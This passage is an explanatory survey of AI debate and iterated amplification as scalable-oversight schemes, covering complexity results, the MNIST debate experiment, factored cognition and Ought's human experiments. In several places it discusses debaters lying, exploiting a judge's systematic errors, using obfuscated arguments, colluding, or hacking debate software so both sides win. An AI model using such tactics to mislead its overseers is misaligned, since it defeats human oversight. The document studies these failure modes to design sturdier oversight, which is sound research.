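If the number of statements can also grow polynomially, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains P and NP and is believed to be much larger than either. It includes the prime count and perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

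The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate gives the right answer. The proof relies on the standard result that every PSPACE problem can take the alternating form above. Alice chooses the "there is" statements, Bob chooses the "for all" statements, and $H$ decides who won. If the true answer is yes, Alice has an opening move that lets her win whatever Bob does, and if it is no, Bob can always defeat her. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying idea to 1981 work on alternating Turing machines.

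Repeatedly halving a computation gives some intuition for why such a simple judge is enough. A computation with limited memory can run for exponentially many steps, but a short record of its memory completely describes its state at any moment. Alice states what the memory holds halfway through and at the end, and Bob points to the half that contains an error. They repeat this within that half, and after a manageable number of rounds they disagree about a single step, which $H$ can check. This particular procedure fails if the steps involve chance, because Alice can choose random events that are each plausible but extremely improbable together.

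The theorem depends on strong idealisations. The judge has limited computing power but never makes a mistake, and the debaters have unlimited computation and play optimally. Irving and colleagues call the comparison an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE.

Unlimited computation is perhaps the most troublesome of these assumptions. Li and colleagues point out that Bob has to determine which of Alice's subclaims is false, which can be far harder than writing them was for Alice. A debater that can solve any PSPACE problem could do this, but a real one might not be able to. Barnes called the assumption "totally unreasonable" and worried about obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the faulty step with reasonable effort.

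The result shows that a judge's limited reasoning power need not restrict debate to questions the judge could answer or check alone. Irving and colleagues infer that once judges are good enough, the main limit becomes the debaters' capacity, but they do not know whether people are good enough judges.

### How little of a debate the judge must inspect

Even a capable human judge is expensive, so it matters how much of a debate the judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this with debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits of the question and transcript that a judge must inspect to be certain of reaching the right verdict.

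They keep the number low with a technique called cross-examination. Suppose the answer comes from a circuit of $s$ logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob then either accepts her work or names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, which takes $\log_2 s$ bits, and then looks up Alice's value for the gate and for its two inputs. The total is

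$$\log_2 s + 3.$$

For a circuit of a million gates, that is about 23 bits. Alice's part of the transcript contains a million bits, but the judge ignores nearly all of them.

The same technique can check the judge's own computation. Alice writes out the reasoning the judge would use to work out who won a long debate, and Bob points to a mistake in it, so the judge doesn't have to read the whole debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the problems debate can decide with a number of queries proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the length of the question, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This is a slightly enlarged version of PSPACE in which the judge also gets some fixed advice for each length of question.

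The number of lookups cannot go much lower. A judge who makes $\ell$ yes-or-no lookups, choosing each based on the results of earlier ones, can reach at most about $2^\ell$ different bits. If every bit of the question could affect the answer, the judge must be able to reach all $n$ bits, which takes at least $\log_2 n$ lookups.

Verifying the answer to a question one million bits long takes at least 20 queries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that around 20 are enough however complex the problem, but their upper bound grows with the logarithm of the computation's size. A circuit of a trillion gates would need up to 43, which is still few.

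Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, had already found that a judge could read even less of the debate. Their judge chooses at random which bits to read and accepts a small chance of error. It can decide any problem in PSPACE by reading a constant number of bits from the debate, without counting what it reads of the question, which it may read in full. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do count reading the question, and by that measure choosing at random reduces the number of queries by at most a few.

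These results are probably more useful for deciding how to structure a debate than for estimating how many minutes a person would need, because reading one bit is much less work than judging a sentence of English. The debaters again have unlimited computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when they don't, and whether debates between language models scale the same way. The judge also reads so little that one mistake can decide the debate. If Bob names a faulty gate and the judge misreads it, Alice wins with a wrong answer.

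### The MNIST experiment

The 2018 paper included one experiment, using MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image and the judge did not. Each debater named a digit, and they took turns revealing one pixel at a time, for a total of four or six. They could not lie about a pixel, but they could choose misleading ones.

The judge was a small neural network that Irving and colleagues had trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels. They kept it fixed during the debates. Training it alongside the debaters would have required the correct answers, which debate is meant to do without. One debater always argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and the winner was the one whose digit the judge rated more likely.

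| Pixels revealed | Classifier alone, random pixels | Debate, lie fixed at the start | Debate, lie left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

Debate raised accuracy a great deal when the liar had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it, even though the experimenters tried all nine false digits for every image and counted a loss for the honest debater if any of them won. The gain was much smaller when the liar could wait to see which wrong digit the pixels came to resemble, because the honest debater then had more possible lies to rule out.

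The successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to a rule that debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them. The easiest way to show that a 5 is not an 8 is to point to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rule did not allow that. An honest debater can lose because the judge has no way to see the decisive evidence.

The experiment left out most of the difficulty of the full proposal. It had no language and no human judge, and the debaters were search programs that tried out moves against the classifier, so no debater learned anything. Irving and colleagues also compared debate only with showing the classifier random pixels. A single honest adviser choosing the pixels would presumably have helped the classifier, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from having an opponent.

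The researchers also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. The debaters could say anything but could reveal only one pixel each. If Alice says that a spot is the cat's green eye, Bob may have to claim that it is a blade of grass. Alice can reply that grass would also be green just above or below that spot, and eventually they disagree about a pixel she can reveal. In informal play, lying was extremely difficult once people knew the game, but they did not run a formal study.

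### Rules that change the judge's job

The MNIST debaters had assigned sides, so one of them always had to lie, which tested the judge. In the game as proposed, the debaters choose what to argue and can agree, so neither has to defend a falsehood. But the judge can no longer assume that exactly one debater is right, because they could both be wrong.

*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) uses a simple mathematical model to analyse debates in which debaters choose their own sides. There are two possible answers, and the debaters pick one in turn, each seeing the earlier choices. Suppose the truth is slightly easier to argue for and the debaters slightly prefer the person to be wrong. With two debaters, both tell the truth, because if the first lied, the second could win by being honest. With three, all of them lie. The side with more debaters now wins, so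 the truth's small advantage no longer matters and the preference for misleading the person decides the outcome. If the lie is slightly easier to argue for, two debaters both lie, even if they slightly prefer the person to be right. The model is very stylised, but it shows that when debaters choose their sides, their honesty can depend entirely on the central claim that the truth is easier to argue for.

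Turn order also affects who wins. With six pixels and a fixed lie, the honest MNIST debater won 90.4% of the time when moving second and 87.4% when moving first. Irving and colleagues suggest having both debaters speak at once, or giving one side a handicap, as in Go. Another option is to hold two debates with the order reversed and judge them together, which doubles the amount the judge has to read.

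Someone also has to decide which disputed point to pursue. Barnes gave the example of two physicists who each say the other has made a mistake. A judge who knows no physics can only guess which accusation to follow up, but the debaters know which mistake is real. She and her colleagues therefore let a debater give up a small part of its score to choose. An honest debater makes up the loss by exposing the flaw, while a dishonest one keeps losing score without finding a flaw.

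This rule came out of a project with human debaters in late 2019, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. They also used the name cross-examination, but for a different rule, which lets a debater question a copy of its opponent saved from earlier in the debate. The copy does not know how the argument developed after that point, so it cannot change the meaning of an ambiguous word to fit. In one debate about melting ice, a debater sometimes counted an air bubble as part of "the iceberg" and sometimes did not.

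Some questions are too hard to settle in the time available. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who says so, but only if the debater can defend the claim. For example, if Alice says that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare, Bob could win by naming an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. If judges accept such claims too easily, debaters will plead ignorance about everything. Developers would notice that, but they might not notice a debater giving a confident answer when it should have admitted ignorance.

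A person does not have to judge every debate. As in RLHF, developers can train a model to predict the judge's verdicts and use its predictions as the reward. Irving and colleagues expect predicting verdicts to take less data and a less capable model than debating, since judging should be easier. They suggest checking the predictor by comparing its verdicts with a person's on the same debates. Barnes added that the predictor needs new human verdicts as the debaters improve, because their arguments will change.

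## What each scheme asks of the supervisor

Amplification and debate both assume a supervisor who cannot judge the model's work unaided, but they give that person different jobs. In amplification, the supervisor chooses what to ask and draws a conclusion from the answers. In debate, two AI systems choose what to argue about, and the supervisor decides which has the better case.

| | Direct human feedback | Amplification | Debate |
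|---|---|---|---|
| What the supervisor sees | A question and one or more finished outputs | A question, a few subquestions, and the current model's answers to them | A question, two answers, and one line of argument about them |
| What the supervisor must be able to do | Recognise good work | Ask useful subquestions and combine the answers | Recognise which side has better support on the point in dispute |
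| Errors the scheme tolerates | Random slips by raters | Random slips, inefficient splitting, and wrong subanswers that the supervisor can catch | Random slips, and false claims that the opponent can expose |
| Why the supervisor can rely on the AI helpers | There are none | Earlier rounds of training taught them to answer honestly | Each debater gains by exposing the other |
| What else must hold of the models | They do not learn to exploit the raters' systematic mistakes | Distillation keeps them honest, and training covers the subquestions that will come up | They are evenly matched, do not collude, and can find the flaws in each other's arguments |

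### What the supervisor sees

Under RLHF, someone rating transit plans would read the plans and pick one. In amplification, the supervisor would also have the model's answers on maintenance costs and likely ridership, but not the work behind them. In debate, the judge might hear nothing about maintenance. If the debaters disagreed about ridership, they could narrow the dispute from the whole network to one line, then to one station, and finally to a passenger count that the judge can look up.

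Rafael Harth, in *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* (2020), describes amplification and debate as two ways of dividing the same tree of questions. Amplification takes a question and its direct subquestions together, while a debate follows a single path from the top of the tree to the bottom. So the supervisor in amplification has to trust the answers to the subquestions, and the judge in a debate has to trust that the debaters chose a path that matters.

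A single path through a debate can still be too long for the judge to take in. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which a person can follow only three at a time. In theory the person can still judge it, just as an amateur can referee a game of Go by checking that each move is legal and counting the score at the end. But they suspect that people would make more mistakes when judging a few statements at a time.

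### Asking, combining and recognising

The computer scientist Wei Dai compared the demands on the supervisor using the task of designing a secure cipher, which includes trying to break each candidate. He suggested that a supervisor in amplification would have to be an expert codebreaker to split the codebreaking into useful parts, while a judge in debate would only have to recognise a successful attack. Christiano disagreed, in a discussion with Irving and Dai. He argued that the supervisor can always split the task crudely by asking the model for two solutions, generating a third at random, having all three evaluated and keeping the best. This takes no knowledge of ciphers, but it amounts to reinforcement learning, and Christiano called it dangerous in the same way because it selects whatever scores well. He wanted a safer split and saw no reason why finding one would take an expert.

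A supervisor who cannot think of good subquestions can still use amplification, but amplification then loses much of its advantage over direct feedback.

The judge in a debate can know very little about the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a long proof in category theory, a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice and Bob agree that the "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. But Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who cannot define any of these terms can see that her denial contradicts what she has accepted. Irving and colleagues expect the example to leave readers uneasy, because a statement can look logical and still hide a flaw.

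In return, the judge has to follow strict conventions. Harth points out that if Bob attacks one step of Alice's argument and the step holds, the judge should rule the whole argument sound without looking at the other steps, trusting that Bob attacked the weakest one.

Combining considerations is harder in debate than in amplification. In amplification, the supervisor sees the costs and benefits of a transit plan side by side and weighs them. In debate, one side has to summarize the evidence, and the other challenges part of that summary. Irving and colleagues say this works when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they are unsure about other cases. Two people can agree on every fact about the plan and still disagree about its overall value, and then there may be no single faulty step for a debater to point to.

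### Which errors wash out

None of the three methods needs a supervisor who is always right, because random errors tend to cancel out. Systematic errors do not, so *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) treats robustness to them as part of what makes a scheme safe. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) that evaluators' biases can cause such errors in oversight protocols.

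Amplification can also tolerate some wrong answers from the model if the supervisor includes checks when splitting the question. The program that stood in for the supervisor in the 2018 experiments did this when finding the shortest route through a network. To choose the first stop, it took one suggestion from the model and a second that might be a random neighbour of the starting point. It discarded any suggestion with no link from the start. If both passed, it asked the model for distances and kept the closer one. When the answers were inconsistent or inconclusive, it returned a question mark instead of guessing. A supervisor who knows what a wrong answer would look like can protect the training data this way. In the permutation task, a wrong number looked like any other number, so the program accepted it.

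Debate relies on each debater to check the other's claims. One debater can say something false at every turn without corrupting the verdict, as long as the other can show the judge at least one of the falsehoods. But competition also makes the judge's systematic errors more harmful, because a debater can win by exploiting them.

### Why the helpers are worth listening to

In amplification, trust builds from the simplest questions, which the supervisor can answer alone. Each later round depends on distillation having produced a model as honest as the composite it imitated. If this fails in one round, the supervisor will have dishonest helpers in the next.

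Christiano and colleagues compare the composite to a human organisation and argue that it should be easier to run. Each copy learns only to solve the problem it is given, so the supervisor does not have to manage office politics or conflicting preferences. But *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that shared weights, data and training may make AI outputs more correlated than human ones. Agreement among five copies could then be little better evidence than one copy's answer. According to the same paper, neither recursive reward modelling nor debate has a good way of combining correlated evidence.

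Debate requires the debaters to be opposed and about equally strong, because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. It does not require anyone to trust either debater. Using one model for both sides makes them about equally strong, but it probably also gives them the same blind spots, so neither will tell the judge about a flaw they both miss.

Opposed rewards remove the obvious motive for collusion, but only while the system that assigns them works as intended. Irving and colleagues consider a debater capable enough to hack the debate software so that both sides win forever. The other debater, Bob, could win by reporting the attempt before it succeeds. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activations from earlier turns. Deliberate lies should then be trivial to discover, though Bob would still have to convince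 the judge.

Training has to maintain these conditions. Two debaters might learn to be honest and so get no more practice at exposing lies, and the first to start lying again could then win.

### The case for near-equivalence

In 2018 Irving and colleagues argued that the schemes were nearly equivalent despite these differences. They divided amplification into three roles: an Answerer that answers questions, a Questioner that proposes subquestions, and a Checker that combines the replies. The Answerer corresponds to Alice and the Checker to the judge. The Questioner corresponds roughly to Bob, but it learns by imitating a person's subquestions, while Bob learns by trying to defeat Alice.

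Complexity theory makes the parallel formal. PSPACE, the class of problems that debate can solve in theory, has two equivalent definitions. One uses games between two opponents with a polynomial number of moves, as debate does. The other uses recursion to a polynomial depth, solving each problem by solving smaller ones, as amplification does. The tree of smaller problems can have exponentially many branches, but a computer can work through it in limited memory because it only has to store the branch it is on. With ideal models and an error-free supervisor, the two schemes should therefore be able to answer the same questions.

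Irving and colleagues compared what debate and amplification assume about people. Debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie in front of a human judge. Amplification assumes that lying is harder than questioning a lie, when a person both asks the questions and judges the replies.

Irving later described both schemes as quick ways of evaluating a tree of computation too large to carry out in full. With unlimited resources, one could explore every branch and would only need to ask whether the full tree gives safe answers when the people in it make their usual mistakes. Because resources are limited, one also has to ask whether training reaches the answers the full tree would give. A systematic human bias can spoil even the full tree's answers, so both schemes may fail whichever one is used. Irving thought that some protocols might still withstand some kinds of bias.

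### Counting primes with a team

The prime count that Alice and Bob argued over also works as an amplification task. To count the primes from 0 to 15, $H$ asks $X$ about 0–7 and gets 4, asks about 8–15 and gets 2, and answers 6. $X$ learned to count primes in ranges of eight numbers by building on ranges of four, which built on ranges of two, which built on $H$'s own tests of single numbers. The whole tree contains 31 questions. $H$ answers 16 of them by testing a number and 15 by adding two counts. The wildcard search in the 2018 experiments has the same structure, since $H$ also split a set in half and added two sums.

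Suppose $X$ wrongly counts 15 as a prime, so it answers 1 for the range 14–15. If the error passes up through training, $X$ will learn to answer 2 for 12–15 and 3 for 8–15, and $H$ will answer 7 for the whole range. $H$ has no reason to object, because all the additions are correct and $H$ sees only that 4 and 3 make 7.

In the debate, Bob led the judge from the same wrong total to the number 15 in four moves. Amplification has no one in Bob's role, so the error disappears only if training returns to 14–15, where $H$ tests 15 directly and $X$ learns the right count. With sixteen numbers this would soon happen. With the $10^{30}$ candidates of the larger example, training could visit only a minute fraction of the small ranges, and $X$ would have to generalise correctly to the rest. Christiano thought debate's main advantage was that a debater who knows about an error deep in the tree can steer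 the argument there, whereas amplification's training may never visit it.

### Two statements or ten levels

Counting takes four levels of splitting in either scheme, but some questions need far fewer in debate. Suppose the task is to find the best of 1,024 vacation destinations, and the supervisor can compare any two. In amplification, $H$ asks $X$ for the best of the first 512 and the best of the other 512, then picks between them. $X$ has to learn to find the best of 512 from the best of each group of 256, and so on down to pairs. Since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, this takes ten levels, with 1,023 comparisons in the full tree. Debate needs only two statements, as the earlier vacation example showed.

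In general, the depth of the amplification tree grows with the logarithm of the number of options, while Irving gives the depth of the debate as constant. The debate can be this short because a single better destination refutes the claim that Alaska is best. When the claim is that there are seven primes below sixteen, Bob has to find the mistake by repeated halving, since no single number refutes the count. Irving and colleagues note that even a dispute about the average of a large data set leads to a debate of logarithmic length. Debate therefore has an advantage in depth only on questions that a short counterexample can settle.

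Extra levels create more chances for error. If each comparison had an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the best destination would win ten in a row about 90% of the time. A judge in the two-statement debate makes only one comparison.

However, Bob chooses which comparison the judge makes. A judge might rank every pair correctly except that they prefer one mediocre resort to the best destination. In the knockout, that resort would probably lose to something else before it met the best destination, so the judge's mistake would never matter. In the debate, Bob would name the resort as soon as Alice gave the right answer, and he would win. A longer debate would give Alice a chance to explain the mistake, but she might not convince the judge. Competition is good at finding rare errors, including the judge's.

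### Feedback on each step or on the whole game

Irving and colleagues admit that the equivalence between amplification and debate is "far from exact". In amplification, the model gets feedback on each step, while a debater gets feedback on the whole game. The simplest forms of amplification also train the model by imitation, while debate trains it with rewards. They argue that developers can adjust these features in either direction, for example by also training debaters on statements written by people.

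Christiano described how close the schemes become when amplification uses reinforcement learning, with a person picking the better of two answers after asking the model subquestions. The main remaining difference is how the model is rewarded for answering a subquestion. Amplification rewards an answer about the range 8–15 by how well it would have done as an answer to that question alone. In debate, the answer has to support what the debater has already said. If Alice has claimed seven primes, she has to add an extra one somewhere, because an honest count for both halves would lose her the game.

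Debaters have a reason to stand by an earlier lie. Irving and colleagues considered removing this incentive by using a new pair of debaters at every step, so that no debater would have a stake in an earlier false statement. But the supervisor, who judges the debate, would then have to score each pair of statements separately, which is harder than picking an overall winner. Similarly, an amateur can easily tell who won a game of Go but has trouble saying which moves were mistakes, even with the whole game to look at.

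Irving wrote that neither he nor Christiano wanted to rely on imitation to make amplification safe, even though it doesn't reward the model for persuading anyone. Christiano's reason was that exactly imitating an expert is generally much harder than doing the expert's task, so the model will only approximate the expert. A robot that approximately copies the movements for picking up a glass may well fail to pick it up. Christiano expected to combine imitation with rewards. If developers do that, the supervisor in amplification has to be hard to fool as well as good at asking questions.

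### Splitting a question and recognising a good split

Researchers use the name *factored cognition* for the idea that people can answer hard questions by splitting them into easier ones. Rohin Shah, who later led the DeepMind paper on amplified oversight, distinguished two versions of the hypothesis in the comments on Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020):

- Under the strong version, a person can either answer any question correctly or split it into subquestions and combine the subanswers into the right answer.
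- Under the weak version, every question with a correct answer has some tree of subquestions that supports it. A person can verify the answers at the bottom, and can verify each answer higher up if the ones below it are correct. The person never approves a wrong answer when the subanswers are right.

Amplification needs the strong version, because the person has to produce the tree. Debate needs only the weak version, in which the person recognises a good tree, but the debaters must be capable enough to find it. With unlimited time, a person who can recognise a good tree could also produce one by searching through every possible tree until one passed. Nobody has that much time, so debate requires less of the supervisor than amplification does.

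Demski doubted whether debate needed factored cognition. His alternative assumes that every bad argument has a *defeater*, an explanation that would show a person what is wrong with it. Suppose someone asks what to do with a $100 bill. One debater suggests buying a kitten. The other replies that the person may have to move to an apartment that bans pets, and suggests buying donuts for the office instead. The first answers that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious for donuts. After each turn, the judge assumes that nothing will defeat the latest statement and decides whether it defeats the one before.

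In Demski's scoring, a debater gains one point for an apparent defeater and loses two when the opponent defeats one of its own statements. The unequal amounts are there to make conceding worthwhile. Suppose a debater has run out of honest replies and considers a lie that the judge will accept for now. If $p$ is the chance that the debate ends before the opponent can answer, and a defeat costs $c$ points, the lie is worth

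$$1 - c(1-p)$$

on average, assuming that the opponent always finds the defeater. With $c = 1$ this equals $p$, so lying beats conceding whenever there is any chance of having the last word. With $c = 2$ it equals $2p - 1$, and conceding is better unless the debate is more likely than not to end.

Demski's judge evaluates each statement on its merits, unlike the judge in the 2018 paper. Demski objected that in the standard theory, the judge accepts claims about huge computations until someone disproves them, which presumes that at least one debater is honest. In his version, later rounds correct the judge's mistakes, such as approving a delivery route because the model called it "democratic". They do not enable the judge to evaluate claims that would otherwise be too hard, and Demski could argue only that his version would handle problems in NP, whose solutions a judge can check.

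In the discussion that followed, Demski conceded that the case for his scoring rule depended on odd assumptions. Under that rule, a debater may let a lie pass because an honest reply risks losing two points to another lie. Shah withdrew his claim that Demski's assumption about defeaters implied the weak version of factored cognition. They agreed that if honest arguments always have convincing dishonest replies too, no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium, because nothing in the game would distinguish honest arguments from dishonest ones. Demski still hoped that honest replies would be easier to find, so his version again depends on Irving and colleagues' assumption that a lie is harder to sustain than to refute.

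### Arguments that never reach the bottom

Both schemes assume that subquestions get easier until a person can check them. Shah pointed out that a careless split can break this assumption. Suppose one person is asked for 100 + 100 and asks a second person for 2 × 100. The second turns that back into 100 + 100 and asks a third, who has no budget left for subquestions and guesses 150. The wrong answer passes back up the chain, even though the first two people did valid algebra. A larger budget would add more rounds of the same rewriting without correcting the answer.

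In iterated amplification, each person sees only one question and the replies to it, so nobody can tell when a chain of questions has led back to where it started. In a debate, the transcript shows the whole argument, so an opponent can point out that it is circular. Shah counted this in debate's favour, though he said he had barely thought about it. A circle longer than the transcript would go unnoticed, and he hoped such a debate would end in a stalemate rather than a win for the dishonest side.

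Demski raised the related problem that a debater can defend a false claim without ever running out of steps. If Alice gives a sound argument that 2 + 2 is 4, Bob can ignore it and argue that 2 + 3 is 6, so 2 + 2 must be 5. He can then defend 2 + 3 = 6 by subtracting one from 2 + 4 = 7, and so on. Shah preferred rules that make each debater challenge a specific claim by the other. The rule that Barnes and her colleagues devised also helps, since it lowers a debater's score each time the debater pursues another point in an endless argument. With rules like these, the judge does not have to recognise an endless argument, but someone has to enforce the rules.

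### Hybrids

Developers could combine the schemes to reduce what either one requires of the supervisor. In the simplest hybrid, which Irving and colleagues proposed for closing the gap in depth, the Questioner learns to expose inconsistencies in the Answerer's replies instead of copying a person's subquestions. The supervisor would then no longer have to think of the revealing question.

However, an inconsistency does not show which answer is wrong. Suppose $X$ correctly says that there are six primes from 0 to 15 but incorrectly gives 3 for the range 8–15. Training a Questioner to find inconsistencies encourages it to ask about 8–15. $H$ then adds 3 to the 4 primes in the range 0–7, gets 7, and may penalize the correct total. A Questioner that imitates a person would find this error only by chance.

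Demski suggested giving the judge amplification instead. A judge who could not settle a point would start a smaller debate about it, using debaters from the previous round of training. He added that such a procedure would need its own safety argument.

Evan Hubinger's *Synthesizing amplification and debate* (2020) trains a single model, $M$, on signals from both schemes. The debaters are amplified, meaning that a person with access to $M$ composes the arguments, though $M$ answers some turns alone to save the person's time. After each argument, the system checks whether it is a sufficient answer, and if not, the debate continues. At the end, the system judges which side's arguments were more helpful. $M$ gets a reward for the winning side's arguments and penalties for differing from what the amplified version would have said and for catastrophic behaviour. Hubinger hoped that tools for inspecting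 the model could help detect such behaviour. Developers can shift the weight between the debate reward and the imitation penalty during training. Debate length has a similar effect. If the first argument is always sufficient, the scheme is pure amplification, and longer debates bring it closer to pure debate.

One commenter objected that the case for debate depends on self-play reaching the equilibrium of a zero-sum game, which isn't guaranteed once people help write the arguments. The commenter gave the example of a rock-paper-scissors player who is biased against paper and plays rock a third of the time when told to play paper. For this person to play an even mix of moves, an adviser has to recommend paper half the time, scissors a third of the time and rock a sixth of the time. The debate reward would push $M$ towards these uneven recommendations, while the imitation penalty would push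 it towards the even mix that the person plays.

Hubinger replied that he mostly wanted the process to end in amplification, and that by then $M$ and its amplified version should give nearly the same answers, so the conflict would largely disappear. In that case, the debate reward helps $M$ learn, but training still aims at HCH, whose quality depends on how well people can split questions.

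## Whether people can split hard questions into easier ones

Amplification's main assumption about the supervisor is that a person coordinating several copies of the model does at least slightly better than a single copy. Christiano and colleagues think this is realistic because human organisations often far outperform individuals.

In Christiano and colleagues' transit example, the supervisor may have to add little. Once copies of the model have answered the subquestions, the supervisor can give all the answers to another copy and ask it for a verdict. Christiano and colleagues expect this copy to give a better verdict than one that never saw the answers, and that improvement is enough to give the model something to learn.

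However, a small gain in every round does not guarantee a large gain in the end. If answer quality could be measured on a scale and each round improved it by 10%, it would nearly double after seven rounds. If the first round added 10%, the second 5%, the third 2.5% and so on, quality would never rise more than about 21% in total. The assumption holds in every round of both cases, but only the first case approaches expert quality. Developers who want expert answers therefore need a stronger assumption.

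### Factored cognition

The stronger form of the factored cognition hypothesis is that people who each do a small piece of the work, and see little of the whole, can together do what would otherwise take an expert. Ought (2018), a non-profit that studied the idea with human participants, described splitting hard questions into "small, mostly context-free pieces" that people can supervise without knowing the big picture.

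In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans explain how strict factored cognition is. If the task is a hard physics problem, each piece has to make sense to someone who has not seen the problem and may not know that it involves physics. Members of most teams, by contrast, usually know the team's goal. The success of human organisations is therefore weaker evidence for factored cognition than for Christiano and colleagues' modest assumption.

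One reason to accept such a harsh restriction is that developers can record thousands of examples of what a person does in ten minutes, but very few of what a person does in ten years.

Goldhaber and Evans call their statement of the hypothesis loose and refer to Christiano's idea of universality for a more precise one. Christiano asks whether a large enough team of people could follow any reasoning that an AI system might use, or whether some good reasoning would be beyond a team of any size. Roughly, a team is universal with respect to a system if it knows everything the system knows. Someone who has heard the team's answer to a question would then learn nothing more by finding out what the system believes. The name recalls universal computers, which can run any program given enough time and memory. The hope is that people above some threshold of ability are universal in a similar way.

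This matters for oversight because a model might recommend a transit design based on a pattern it found in the ridership data. If the team cannot find or understand the pattern, even with help, it cannot tell a good recommendation from one that serves some other purpose. Universality is a demanding standard because it compares the team with the system it oversees, which keeps improving.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

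Goldhaber and Evans tested a version of factored cognition from September to November 2018. They recruited 103 volunteer programmers to work on Project Euler, a collection of problems that need both a mathematical idea and working code. One of the simpler problems is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each programmer had ten minutes to work in a shared document and code editor before handing over to someone who had not seen the problem.

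The players started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. A player working alone would have taken 20 to 90 minutes, so some of the chains may have stopped too early. Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare relay with solo work, and they thought players might improve with practice. They concluded only that relay is probably less efficient for inexperienced players.

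On one problem, a chain of 41 players made substantial progress, but none of them fixed a bug in a single line of the code. Finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the code, and ten minutes was rarely enough for both. One player described using a whole turn to read ten pages of notes. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. That job required no understanding of the wider problem, but somebody had to understand enough of the problem to see that the test would help.

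A common objection to factored cognition is that some insights come only to a person who has the whole problem in mind. Christiano and colleagues have a partial reply, which is that the trained model need not solve the problem in pieces as the supervisor did. But a model that learns by imitation is trained only on the answers that the composite produced. If no combination of small pieces yields the insight, it never enters the training data. Training with rewards partly avoids this, because the model can propose the idea and the supervisor, with help, only has to recognise that it works.

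The relay was also an imperfect test of amplification. The players worked in a chain and could read everything their predecessors had left, whereas amplification uses a tree in which each person sees only one question and the answers to its subquestions. Goldhaber later said that the experiment settled little about factored cognition, because the difficulty could have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

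### Checking an argument one step at a time

Ought moved closer to the tree structure in 2019 with software called Mosaic, which showed each participant one part of the tree. At first, participants split a task, delegated the parts and used the results to finish it. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) calls this factored generation and reports that the organisation switched in March 2019 to factored evaluation, in which participants divide up the work of checking an answer.

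The main published result is Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). In each trial, an expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, true or false, using subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations to rebut it. Judges who had not read the review each saw a single step and estimated how likely the claim was, given the evidence for it. At least four judges assessed each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

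The researchers collected 2,722 judgements and compared three versions of each argument:

| What the judges evaluated | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations, one step at a time | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

People who saw only pieces could therefore tell some good arguments from bad ones. But Ought chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the data. It chose a separate rule for each version, aiming to accept as many true claims as possible while rarely accepting false ones. Choosing the rules this way was enough to raise accuracy on bare claims to 55%, even though the judges had been guessing. For the full arguments, the chosen rule passed a step if roughly the most sceptical judge gave it a probability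 above 23%. When Ought instead used the middle judgement and a threshold of 75%, accuracy fell from 69% to 55%. The results do not show whether adding subclaims made a real difference.

The judges disagreed widely about the same step. They were also too generous, since their average estimate for most steps was above 50% even when the claim was false. Ought had expected that averaging over several people would smooth out occasional errors, but the errors were frequent and unevenly spread. Under one fairly lenient rule, the judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these cases they had not noticed that a piece of evidence was missing.

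For example, one false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached a global audience despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that the political statement was the reason for the excitement. The reviewer in fact admired the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point out this gap because the rules allowed rebuttals only as quotations, and a quotation cannot show that something is absent from the review.

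The experiment also leaves largely untested amplification's assumption that the supervisor can break questions down. Experts who had read the whole review built the trees, and the participants only checked them. The experiment therefore came closer to testing the weak version of factored cognition that Rohin Shah thought debate required, in which people recognise a good tree without having to produce one. The evidence that people can do this is mildly encouraging for arguments of about four steps, but it does not cover longer ones.

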